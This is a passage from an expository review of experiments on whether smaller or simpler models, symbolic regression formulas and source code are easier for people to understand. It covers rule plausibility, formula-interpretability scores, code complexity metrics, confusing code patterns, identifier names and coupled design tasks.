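People sometimes find a model too short. Igor Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision-tree program for this reason. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which listed the weight of every piece of evidence for and against a conclusion. Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač later added "supporting factors" to short rules. These were facts that were not needed to apply a rule but differed markedly between the groups it separated. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions.

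Ryszard Michalski's 1983 distinction between discriminative and characteristic rules helps to explain why. A discriminative rule gives just enough to tell one category from the others, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant". A characteristic rule describes what members of the category have in common, so it would also mention the size, tusks, ears and thick grey skin. A complexity penalty favours the discriminative rule, but a doctor checking whether a diagnosis makes sense may need the characteristic rule, because it gives more facts to compare with the patient.

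Familiarity with the subject also affects how understandable people find a model. Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets. The students judged the larger models more understandable for a dataset about labour agreements, which they were likely to know something about, but preferred the smaller models for one about prescribing contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help readers who have the background to make sense of them. Piltaver and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that complexity reduces understandability, but only the contact-lens result supports that.

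Later crowdsourced experiments tested the preference more directly. The 390 participants, all in English-speaking countries, saw pairs of machine-made rules and said which was more plausible. Each pair had a longer and a shorter rule that covered the data about equally well. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities and film ratings. In the first experiment, which collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs, people tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms and cities, while length made no significant difference for traffic and films.

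Some of this preference may come from misreading "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", the word combines two groups, but in a rule it narrows the group to cases that meet both conditions. When the experimenters added test questions to make sure people read "and" in the logical sense, the preference for longer rules was no longer significant in rules about cities, though it persisted in those about mushrooms.

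The preference also resembles the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. They described a woman called Linda in a way that fits the stereotype of a feminist, and 85% of people said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The added detail fits Linda's description but can't make the claim more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An extra condition could make a rule sound convincing in a similar way. In the crowdsourced experiments, one condition that seemed highly relevant was often enough to make a whole rule more plausible.

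People also paid no measurable attention to how many films a rule covered. When they saw both this number and how often each rule was right, they favoured the rules that were right more often. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely, so a reader who ignores the number of cases may prefer a long rule whose good record comes from a small sample.

### Preferring a model and understanding it

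People in the plausibility experiments never had to use the rules they chose, and if they had, they might have made more mistakes with the longer ones. In studies that measured both opinion and performance, the two agreed only some of the time. In the alien experiments, people rated rules as harder to use when the rules had more lines, terms or concepts, much as they took longer to answer. Lage and colleagues caution that online workers may like whatever lets them finish sooner, since they earn the same for less time. Piltaver's readers also rated questions as more difficult when they took longer to answer them.

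These ratings were about a question that people had just answered, which is different from general confidence in a model. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the short visible model than in the long hidden one, but did not follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment. In a 2015 study of software that advises doctors, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan found that very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

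Crowdworkers' preference for longer rules is therefore poor evidence that longer rules are easier to understand. The doctors' complaints deserve more weight, because a specialist who says that a rule is too short may have noticed that it leaves out something important, and noticing omissions is part of reviewing. Some evidence also suggests that fuller explanations can improve understanding itself. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how complete and how truthful the explanations of a recommendation program were, and found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the program worked. Their study was qualitative, and it examined explanations of a program rather than the program's own rules.

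Experiments have now at least partly answered both halves of Pazzani's complaint. People usually work through smaller models faster, and sometimes more accurately, but size is clearly not the only factor. There may be no single proxy that suits every subject area, since the readers in Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) tended to favour different proxies on different datasets.

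### Results by task

The benefit of a smaller model depends on what the reader has to do with it:

| Reader's task | Effect of a smaller or simpler model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the output for one case | Faster; more accurate for decision trees and for the price model with visible weights | Slack and colleagues; Lage and colleagues; Piltaver and colleagues; Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
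| Answer a "what if" question | Faster for decision sets; more accurate for decision trees | Lage and colleagues; Slack and colleagues |
| Check a statement or a recommendation | Faster, with no clear change in accuracy | Lage and colleagues; Piltaver and colleagues |
| Find an unusual property in a tree | Possibly faster, but not significantly | Piltaver and colleagues |
| Choose the more plausible rule | No preference for shorter rules; longer ones preferred in two subjects out of four | Crowdsourced comparisons |
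| Follow sound advice | A short visible formula did no better than a hidden model; a long visible formula did worst | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| Correct a bad prediction | No strong effect of the number of features; visible weights made people worse at it in three experiments out of four | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |

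## Surveys and expert ratings of mathematical formulas

Trees, rule sets and price models are fairly easy to work through one step at a time. Symbolic regression often produces less familiar formulas, such as a logarithm inside a square root, and only a few research groups have tested how well people read them. The groups used quite different tasks, and their results conflict on how much a formula's length matters.

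### Copying formulas from memory

Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, wanted a way to choose scatterplots whose axes people can understand, since an axis may stand for a formula that combines several measurements. They showed formulas to 20 people who had graduate degrees or were studying for them. Each formula stayed on the screen for ten seconds. People then wrote it down from memory with a tablet pen and rated how easy it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). After five warm-up formulas, everyone saw the same 25 in random order. These are eight of them:

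| Formula | Size | Median rating | Correct copies, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5t | 3 | 0.03 | 20 |
| exp(√(log t²)) | 5 | 0.25 | 19 |
| 0.2t + uy | 7 | 0.25 | 20 |
| exp((t + u)(z − 1)) | 8 | 0.48 | 13 |
| log x + log y − log t − log x | 11 | 0.38 | 12 |
| tx/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 0.63 | 2 |
| ((log t)√u + (t + x) − y²)/(tz) | 16 | 0.85 | 0 |
| tx + uy + zy + xu + tz | 19 | 0.64 | 2 |

Size is the number of nodes in a formula, counting squaring as one node. Every formula of size 7 or less got a median rating of 0.3 or lower, where 0.25 means "easy", and at least 16 people copied it correctly. Above that size, people soon rated the formulas as harder. Across all 25 formulas, size accounted for 79% of the variation in the median ratings, and the number of operations for 80%. People also tended to rate a formula as harder when fewer of them could copy it.

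People copied some formulas much more accurately than others of the same size. Twelve people correctly copied the row of four logarithms, but only two correctly copied the difference of two fractions. The logarithms repeat one pattern, while the fractions arrange the letters differently each time. People rated the sum of five products, one of the two longest formulas in the study, easier than two shorter formulas that nobody copied correctly.

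Icke and Rosenberg fitted an equation to the ratings and concluded that length and nesting make a formula harder, while a small number of compact blocks (distinguishable groups of terms) makes it easier. Their equation fits closely, with a correlation of 0.96, but it has four weights for only 25 formulas, and the weights are hard to interpret separately. For example, larger blocks lower the predicted difficulty if nothing else changes, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that compact blocks help.

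The task mostly measured what people can take in at a glance, and a person can copy a formula without understanding it. In the row of logarithms, log x is both added and subtracted, so x has no effect on the result. People could get full marks without noticing this, though a reviewer ought to notice it. Similarly, 19 people correctly copied exp(√(log t²)), which has no real value when t is between −1 and 1. A reviewer can also study a formula for longer than ten seconds, so length should matter less.

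### A score learned from quiz answers

People taking Virgolin and colleagues' quiz could look at the formula while they answered. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and Twitter, and got 334 responses in about 35 days. Each person answered four questions on simulatability and four on decomposability, for a total of 2,672 answers. The questions came from a bank of 2,000 questions about 1,000 randomly generated formulas.

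Some simulatability questions were about a formula's numerical outputs, and others asked people to pick its correct graph. The decomposability questions asked whether a formula stays within bounds, always has a value, reaches zero or goes negative as one variable changes. Every question had four options, and people rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

Virgolin and colleagues then looked for a formula that predicts the results. They described each quiz formula by four counts:

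- its size in nodes
- its operations
- its non-arithmetic operations, meaning those other than +, −, × and ÷, such as sines and square roots
- its consecutive compositions, where one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another

They pooled the answers for formulas with the same four counts and dropped any pool with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. For each one they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80% of the answers were correct and the average confidence was two-thirds, the result would be 53%. If everyone answered correctly but with the lowest confidence, it would be zero. The best linear fit was

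score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive compositions.

A higher score means a formula should be easier to interpret. Adding another variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operation. Putting a sine directly around an existing square root lowers it by 8.6 points, more than nine times as much.

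De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, in *SRBench++*, give a pair of formulas for which this difference matters. They point out that f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and f(x) + h(x)·g(x) has eight, but that the longer one can be easier to reason about. If f, g and h are all non-arithmetic functions, the learned score agrees with them. The table also applies it to some formulas from earlier sections and two from Icke and Rosenberg's experiment:

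| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Compositions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(g(h(x))) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |
| f(x) + h(x)·g(x) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 64.8 |
| sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 65.3 |
| sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 69.8 |
| c√L | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73.9 |
| c√(L/g) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 73.0 |
| exp(√(log t²)) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 49.0 |
| tx + uy + zy + xu + tz | 19 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 70.8 |

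The score also ranks Desmond's two sine formulas in the order a physicist would expect. The two pendulum formulas score almost the same, but the one without gravity does slightly better.

The last two rows show how far the two studies' results differ. By the learned score, the sum of five products should be much easier than the nested exponential, but only 2 of Icke and Rosenberg's 20 participants could copy the sum, while 19 could copy the exponential. The difference in tasks most likely explains this. Ten seconds is too short to memorise five products, but anyone with a calculator and the formula in view can evaluate them. The exponential is quick to memorise, but its behaviour is harder to work out. If so, length mainly affects how quickly a reader can take in a formula, and nesting mainly affects how well they can work out what it does. The comparison extends the score somewhat beyond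 its data, since the quiz formulas had no exponentials or logarithms.

The score is also imprecise. It explained about half the variation in the pooled answers (R² was 0.51 on the fitting data and 0.55 on held-out data), and its average error was 26%. The 7.2-point gap between f(g(h(x))) and f(x) + h(x)·g(x) is small by comparison, so the score is only weak evidence about any single pair.

Virgolin and colleagues treated simulatability and decomposability as equally good measures and combined the answers, so the score cannot show whether a formula is easy to evaluate but its behaviour is easy to misjudge. They also combined experts' answers with beginners' because they had too few respondents to analyse the two groups separately.

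### Searching with the learned score

Virgolin and colleagues next used the learned score to guide symbolic regression with NSGA-II. One search minimised prediction error and node count, and the other minimised prediction error and maximised the score. They ran each search 50 times on each of 13 datasets, five synthetic and eight from real measurements.

The searches produced noticeably different formulas. Near the accurate end of the front, formulas from the learned score were often slightly longer but had fewer non-arithmetic operations and less nesting. When the search minimised node count, even very small formulas relied on functions such as sines and logarithms, because one function can bend a curve while adding only a single node. At the simple end, the two searches could return practically the same formula. In one pair of runs on Boston house prices, they returned x₁₃ − x₆ and x₆ −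 x₁₃, which are equivalent because the program rescales every formula to fit the data.

The learned score also led to more accurate formulas. On a dataset called Tower, formulas from the learned-score search near the accurate end of the front had a median of nine nodes and left 29% of the variation in the training data unexplained. Those from the node-count search had a median of six nodes and left 37% unexplained. The scores suggest that the longer formulas typically used only arithmetic and the shorter ones did not. At this end, the learned-score search did significantly better on new data for nine of the 13 datasets.

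This comparison matches formulas by their position on each front, not by length, so some of the gain may come from the extra nodes. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that it may also come from a more varied population, because a score based on four counts instead of one lets more formulas survive without dominating each other.

Nobody tested the resulting formulas on readers. Virgolin and colleagues inspected examples themselves and judged the most complex formulas from the learned score to be at least as easy to interpret as those from the node-count search. They acknowledge that the formulas may look clearer only because the score penalises non-arithmetic operations. The quiz also used random formulas, whereas the search selects formulas with unusually high scores, and the score may relate differently to understanding for those.

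Leonardo Custode and Giovanni Iacca later adopted the score in work on evolving decision trees, but many developers still use size instead. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) reports node count "to assess interpretability". *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes its formulas as reasonably small and says they "stand a chance of being interpretable", but does not interpret them.

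### Formulas tailored to one person

People who use a single score assume that roughly the same things make formulas hard for everyone. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) avoid that assumption with ML-PIE, a system that learns what one particular user finds interpretable. During a genetic search, which takes about ten minutes, the user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns from these choices, and its estimate of interpretability replaces node count as the search's second objective. To save the user's time, the system asks about the formulas for which the network's estimates are least certain.

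The researchers tested ML-PIE on 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden, with data on Boston house prices and German credit decisions. At the end of a run, each student compared formulas from that run with formulas of similar accuracy from earlier searches, which had used either node count or the 2020 score. The students did not know which was which.

For the simpler formulas, it made little difference which search had produced them. For more complex ones, the students preferred the tailored formulas to those from the 2020 score by almost 15% on the house prices and 10% on the credit data. They also preferred the tailored formulas to those from the node-count search by 20% on the house prices, but on the credit data they preferred the node-count formulas by about 7%. Virgolin and colleagues think node count did well there because even a simple sum predicts credit decisions fairly accurately,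 so there was little to gain from complicated functions.

The students never directly compared formulas from the 2020 score with those from node count, but these margins allow an indirect comparison. Against the tailored formulas, those from the 2020 score did slightly better than those from node count on house prices and clearly worse on credit. These results give no consistent reason to think that people prefer formulas from the learned score.

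Virgolin and colleagues also measured how much the students' tastes differed. They used each student's network to rank about 9,000 formulas and compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the difference expected from a random order. The average difference between two students' rankings was 0.13, compared with 0.25 between a student's ranking and a ranking by node count, although some pairs of students disagreed much more. The networks may exaggerate the agreement, because the researchers had trained all of them on the 2020 score before the students made any choices.

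However, the clicks are weak evidence about understanding. The screen showed each formula's size, which could have encouraged students to choose the smaller number. The variables had names like x₁₀, and nobody told the students what they stood for. The housing data include a variable related to race, and the credit data include one on sex. A student who preferred x₁₀ − x₁₁ could not tell whether the formula used one of these variables, which a reviewer would want to know.

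The network's only inputs were counts, such as the number of operations, constants and different variables, so it could not detect parts that do nothing. One formula it placed near the interpretable end, x₁₂/(−2.75) × (−0.25), simplifies to x₁₂/11. Another, whose error doubled on new data, contained x₈ + x₉ + x₅ − x₈ − x₂, where x₈ cancels.

*An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a more general version of ML-PIE on 42 students. This time the students tended to prefer the formulas from the earlier, untailored searches. Each student had made only about 50 choices by the end of a run, compared with about 100 in the first study, and the network often failed to predict which formula they would pick.

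The tailored formulas did better among students who gave a lot of feedback. That fits the explanation that the network needs more examples, but students chose how much feedback to give, and those who gave more may have differed in other ways. The new network also had more to learn because it used a longer and more general description of each formula. Nadizar and colleagues had already found in simulations that the network usually ranked formulas poorly with fewer than 50 choices.

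Like the crowdworkers who preferred longer rules, the students in both studies only stated a preference and did not have to use either formula.

### One expert's trust in COVID-19 models

None of these participants reviewed formulas from their own field. The closest example was part of a 2022 symbolic regression competition, which de Franca and colleagues analyse in *SRBench++*. The competing programs had to produce formulas that forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease expert and one of the organisers, then rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" for each formula, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

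The expert could see the formula, graphs of its predictions, the name of the program, its accuracy and a simplicity score. The simplicity score is −log₅ of the number of nodes, rounded to one decimal place, so it differs between four and five nodes but not between 85 and 90. Under the judging rules published by SRBench (2022), she was to take accuracy and simplicity into account "to a reasonable extent", but could prefer a longer formula if its parts made more sense. The rules give the example of a medical formula containing the body mass index, which a doctor would recognise, compared with a shorter one containing atan(log(√age)/height).

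The organisers combined accuracy, simplicity and trust using a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. In the results on the SRBench website, a program called uDSR came first with 5.75, followed by QLattice with 5.21, and PySR came sixth out of eight with 4.17. De Franca and colleagues describe uDSR's winning formula as a fairly simple and plausible linear model with one interaction. The totals are presumably based on ranks, as in the competition's other track, because the raw values could not produce a total above 3. R² is never more than 1, and the harmonic mean of three positive numbers can't exceed three times the smallest.

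This ranking does not show whether experts trust short formulas, because the score combines trust with accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one program ranks 8 for accuracy, 8 for simplicity and 3 for trust, with 8 the best, and another ranks 8 for accuracy, 3 for simplicity and 8 for trust. Both get a combined score of 5.1, although the expert trusts the long formula more than the short one.

Publishing the trust ratings separately would help, but it would not isolate the effect of size. Majumder saw the simplicity score before she gave her rating, so size may have influenced the rating even if it did not affect how well she understood the formula. The formulas also differed in accuracy, variables and operations. De Franca and colleagues mention that she looked at the expression only when it had "a reasonable size", so her ratings of the longest formulas may depend mostly on the graphs. With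 only one expert, it is also impossible to separate a general tendency from personal taste.

A better test would give several experts pairs of formulas with the same accuracy and variables but different lengths, without showing any scores. The experts would also have to do more than rate their trust, since they may trust a formula and still miss its faults. De Franca and colleagues see expert inspection as an open problem. Before comparing formulas, an expert has to decide what counts as interpretable, and comparing every possible pair would take far too long.

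One track of the 2023 competition used a jury to judge interpretability, according to Cava Lab's *Symbolic Regression GECCO Competition* (2023). Four teams submitted formulas with their own written interpretations, and the jury scored each submission as a whole. The rules allowed a large model with a very good interpretation to beat a small model with a weaker one. SR-Forest won this track but came sixth out of ten in the other, which scored only accuracy and node count. The tracks used different data, though, and a high jury score may reflect a well-written analysis more than a readable formula.

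### Language models in place of readers

Since experts are scarce, some researchers now use language models to judge or explain formulas. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a language model scores candidate formulas on accuracy and "physical interpretability". Its instructions are to compare accuracy and error first, then interpretability. A score like this is another proxy and would need checking against people, as node count does.

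Mayrhuber and colleagues built a system in which one language model explains a formula and another tries to reconstruct it from the explanation. Explanations can have five levels of detail. The first gives only the overall trend. The second names each term and the direction of its effect, the third adds the relative sizes of the effects, and the fourth covers curves and interactions. The fifth is a complete term-by-term account. An explanation passes if the reconstructed formula closely matches the original at 200 test points. If it fails, the first model tries again at the next level.

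Of 250 runs, 84% ended with an explanation that passed, and 57% passed at one of the first two levels. Longer formulas did not always need more detail. The formulas for a diabetes dataset had 9 to 13 nodes and typically passed at the second level, while a seven-node formula with an interaction between variables typically needed the third. Like the quiz results, this suggests that how the parts combine matters as well as how many there are.

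However, the levels may be an imprecise measure of detail. Knowing the direction of each effect is not enough to reconstruct a formula's constants, so many explanations that passed at the second level probably included numbers the instructions had not asked for.

An explanation can also be faithful to a formula that fits the data poorly. On one synthetic dataset, the formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation, but 90% of the runs produced an explanation that passed. A reviewer reading one of these explanations would learn what the formula computes, but not how poorly it fits the data.

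Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test any of the explanations with people. They would like to know whether domain experts find the second-level explanations useful or would understand a formula better from a longer explanation.

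## Experiments with programmers and engineers

Programmers spend much of their working time reading code, and software companies have long wanted a number that shows which code will be hard to read. Researchers have therefore tested far more people on reading code than on reading formulas. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations from ten earlier studies. There is much less research on engineers who work with circuits and machines.

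### Three scores for one function

The simplest score for code is the number of lines. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a program. It starts at 1 and adds 1 for every decision, such as an "if" or a loop. Cognitive complexity also counts breaks in the top-to-bottom flow, but it adds more when one break is nested inside another. The company SonarSource introduced it because cyclomatic complexity is a better measure of how many tests a function needs than of how hard the function is to maintain (Campbell, *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*).

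This function looks for the first number in a list that has already appeared:

```
function firstRepeat(list)
    for i from 1 to length(list)
        for j from 1 to i - 1
            if list[i] = list[j]
                return list[i]
    return nothing
```

It has six lines. Its two loops and one "if" are three decision points, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4. Its cognitive complexity is 6, because the outer loop adds 1, the loop inside it adds 2 and the "if" inside both loops adds 3.

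Another function chooses a postage class with three separate checks, one after another: over 20 kilograms, over 5 and over 1. It also has three decisions and a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but nothing is nested, so its cognitive complexity is only 3. Most programmers would probably agree that it is easier to understand.

SonarSource first checked the score by studying whether teams on 22 open-source projects fixed the code it flagged. It counted teams that did as accepting the score, and the acceptance rate was 77%. This shows that developers were willing to rewrite the code, but it doesn't show that they understood the new version better, and a team can also rewrite code just to lower its score.

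### Why three studies reached different conclusions

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested 121 measures, including line counts, cyclomatic complexity, the quality of comments and the reader's experience. The study used 50 methods (named blocks of code), each 30 to 70 lines long, from ten real Java systems. Of the 63 participants, 13 were professional developers and most of the others were bachelor's students. Each participant read up to eight methods, could consult the surrounding code and the web, and said whether they understood each method. If they said yes, they then answered three questions about the method without being able to see it.

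Scalabrino and colleagues found that no single measure predicted understanding well. After they removed measures that largely duplicated others, 73 were left, and 51 of these had no meaningful correlation with any of their indicators of understanding. The strongest correlation was about 0.16. Combining measures helped somewhat. The best combination had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of questions people got right, but its predictions were still off by an average of about one question out of three.

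Scalabrino and colleagues also measured false confidence, which is especially relevant to reviewers. In about a fifth of the evaluations, people said they understood a method and then got at most one question right. Only two measures had even a slight correlation with this false confidence, and the number of lines was not one of them. They later interviewed five experienced developers about the most misleading method. One of them had to be asked to explain it before he realised that he did not know why it contained a loop.

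Muñoz Barón and colleagues got a more encouraging result for cognitive complexity. They calculated it for 427 pieces of code from the ten studies, including Scalabrino's, and compared it with how people had done:

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 |
| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.29 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 |

People took longer over code with higher complexity scores and rated it as harder, but they were only slightly less accurate. Correlations between scores and accuracy ranged from −0.52 to 0.57 across the individual studies. Muñoz Barón and colleagues did not run the same analysis for line counts, so the correlation between scores and time doesn't show that nesting matters more than length.

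Peitek (2022), in *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension*, describes a brain-imaging experiment that he and four colleagues published in 2021 as *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*. Nineteen students lay in a scanner and worked out what 16 short Java programs would print. Each program had 12 to 26 lines, no helpful names and a 60-second time limit. The students solved 72% of them. Longer programs had fewer correct answers (a correlation of −0.46), as did programs with more data dependencies (−0.41). A data dependency is a link between the place where a value is set and a place that uses it. Cyclomatic complexity had almost no correlation with correct answers (−0.09), time or brain activity.

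Six of the programs had exactly 17 lines, but they were far from equally difficult:

| Program | Cyclomatic complexity | Data dependencies | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a hurricane | 7 | 13 | 100% | 21.5 s |
| Raise a number to a power | 4 | 8 | 79% | 33.3 s |
| Check for a palindrome | 4 | 17 | 79% | 38.4 s |
| Sort four elements | 7 | 61 | 79% | 41.4 s |
| Convert binary to decimal | 4 | 10 | 68% | 42.3 s |
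| Average an array | 3 | 17 | 47% | 49.0 s |

The program with the fewest paths was the hardest of the six. Peitek points out that in the hurricane program, people could stop reading the "if" statements once they found the one that applied. Cyclomatic complexity counts every path, but this task required readers to follow only one. A reviewer would usually have to consider all of them.

The three studies disagree partly for statistical reasons. Scalabrino and colleagues correlated their measures with individual evaluations, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the results for each piece of code. Averaging removes the large differences between readers. In Scalabrino's data, different people's scores on the same method varied slightly more than one person's scores on different methods. Planton's correlations for tone sequences were also much lower for individuals than for group averages.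 The studies also report correlations on different scales. Scalabrino's 0.16 is about 0.25 on Muñoz Barón's scale, so their results are slightly closer than they appear.

The outcomes differ too. Scalabrino asked, for instance, what the abbreviation "CMS" meant or what an outside library was for. Answering these questions takes background knowledge, which a count of loops and lines can't measure. Peitek's students only had to calculate an output. They also had a strict time limit, which probably explains why length affected their accuracy more than their speed. Without a limit, people can take longer over difficult code and still get it right, as Lage's readers did with the alien rules.

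Most of the code tested also had low complexity scores. In eight of the ten studies that Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled, no snippet had a cognitive complexity above 14, and SonarSource's tool by default flags only functions above 15. The correlation of 0.54 therefore comes mostly from code that the tool would not flag. Peitek's programs had cyclomatic complexities of only 3 to 8, so his experiment cannot rule out an effect at higher values.

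A reviewer needs to both trace a program's output and explain its purpose. Nadia Kasto and Jacqueline Whalley analysed the exam answers of 93 students in a first Java course. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were related to how well students traced a program's output, but no measure correlated significantly with how well they explained its purpose in plain English.

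In the brain-imaging study, the students sorted the programs by difficulty after the scan, and this ranking correlated more strongly with the share of correct answers (−0.77) than any of the four main measures did. However, they had already tried to solve the programs by then. Opinions are less reliable when people can see a score. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2021), Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues showed developers a comprehensibility score next to the code. The score strongly influenced how comprehensible the developers judged the code to be, but it did not appear to affect their speed or accuracy on questions about the code. The expert who rated the COVID-19 formulas may have been influenced in the same way.

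### When the shorter version is harder

Comparing two versions of a program that do the same thing can test whether shortening code makes it easier to understand. Correlations between length and difficulty cannot show this, because long and short programs usually do different things.

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for tiny patterns that make programmers misread code, which they call atoms of confusion. Several of these are abbreviations, as in these examples in the language C:

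| Short version | Longer version with the same effect |
|---|---|
| `b = a++;` | `b = a; a = a + 1;` |
| `if (n % 2)` | `if (n % 2 != 0)` |
| `x = p ? y : z;` | `if (p) { x = y; } else { x = z; }` |

In the first row, if a is 5, then b becomes 5 and a becomes 6. A reader who thinks the increase happens first will expect b to be 6. The longer version makes the order explicit.

In one experiment, 73 participants made significantly more mistakes with code containing confusing patterns than with equivalent code that avoided them. A second experiment with 43 people used larger programs and had a similar result. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) reports a repeat of the test with 132 computer science students. For 7 of the 14 patterns studied, students were between 2.7 and 56 times as likely to make a mistake when the pattern was present. The students were beginners, and experienced Java programmers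 may well do better.

The patterns are common in professional code. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted occurrences of 15 of them in 14 widely used C and C++ projects and found one every 23 lines on average. It also found a strong correlation between the patterns and bug fixes, although that does not prove the patterns caused the bugs.

The experiments show that a search which rewards shorter code can save a few symbols and make the result easier to misread. They don't show that brevity itself confuses people, because some confusing patterns are longer than their clearer versions. In C, for example, a number that starts with zero is in base eight, so 013 means eleven, and the clearer version, 11, is one character shorter.

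These experiments score understanding by whether people predict the right output, which can be misleading. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, asked programmers to talk through their reasoning and found that some reached the right answer without understanding the code, while others understood it but answered incorrectly. A reviewer who tests a design by hand on a few inputs could also get the right answers without realizing that they don't understand the design.

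Programmers can also shorten code by shortening names. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find faults in 15-line functions. The variables were named with full words, abbreviations or unrelated single letters, and the code was otherwise the same. Developers found the faults 19% faster with full words than with the shorter names. Abbreviations and single letters did not differ significantly, so an abbreviation such as "cst" for "customer" seems to lose most of the benefit of a full word.

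In one of their examples, a login function wrongly compares the password with the user's name. The mistake is visible in the line itself when the identifiers are full words, but with single letters the reader sees only that a is compared with b and has to remember what each stands for. Both versions have the same line count, node count and cyclomatic complexity.

The result covers only speed, because Hofmeister and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to find a fault after three attempts. But the task is closer to a reviewer's work than almost any other task in this area, and the participants were professionals. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, found a similar advantage for names made of several words. The 88 Java developers found logic faults about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, vaguer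 ones. The advantage disappeared when the developers looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which people can find without understanding the code.

Readers in Scalabrino's study were slightly more likely to say they understood a method when its names were short (a correlation of −0.12 with average name length). This is weak evidence from different code, but it fits earlier experiments in which people's preferences did not match their performance.

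Repetition also makes code longer, but it can make it easier to understand. Jbara and Feitelson (2014), in *On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension*, gave people versions of the same function that differed in regularity, meaning how much they repeated the same structure. People understood the more regular versions better, even though those versions had similar or higher line counts and cyclomatic complexity. Once readers had worked out one instance, they could skim the rest. One developer whom Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed similarly said that repetition and alignment in the study's easiest method let him ignore parts he didn't need to read.

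Regular code can have many lines but a short description. Ten similar lines count as ten, but describing them with a repeat instruction takes only a few more symbols than describing one. The result is therefore evidence against counting lines and, if anything, in favour of measuring how far the code can be compressed. It doesn't show that programmers should replace the ten lines with the compressed version, since readers may find the pattern easier to see when it is written out.

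People wrote the code in all of these experiments. A program written by an AI system could have the same length and nesting but a less familiar structure, or names that make its logic look tidier than it is. These experiments don't show how well reviewers would understand such a program.

### Connections between parts

Longer programs tend to have more connections between their parts. In Peitek's study, they also had more data dependencies (a correlation of 0.59), so we can't tell from his results whether length or dependencies caused the difficulty. Engineering researchers have separated size from connections more cleanly by keeping the number of parts the same and changing how the parts interact.

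In a shower with separate hot and cold taps, each tap changes both the temperature and the flow, so correcting one disturbs the other. A mixer with one control for temperature and another for flow also has two controls and two results, but a person can set each result without changing the other. Engineers call the first arrangement coupled and the second uncoupled.

Nicholas Hirschi turned this idea into a computer task in his MIT master's thesis, *Design, cognition, and complexity* (2000). He published an experiment with Daniel Frey in 2002. People adjusted a set of inputs until every output reached its target, without seeing the equations that linked them. With four inputs and four outputs, an uncoupled task has four links because each input affects one output, while a fully coupled task has 16 because every input affects every output. People coped well with extra variables in uncoupled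 tasks, but in coupled tasks the time they needed rose steeply with each added variable.

Grogan and de Weck (2016), in *Collaboration and complexity*, gave similar tasks to ten groups of three people. Each group completed 42 tasks that varied in the number of variables, the degree of coupling and the number of people working together. For highly coupled tasks, completion time again grew geometrically with the number of variables, so each added variable multiplied the time.

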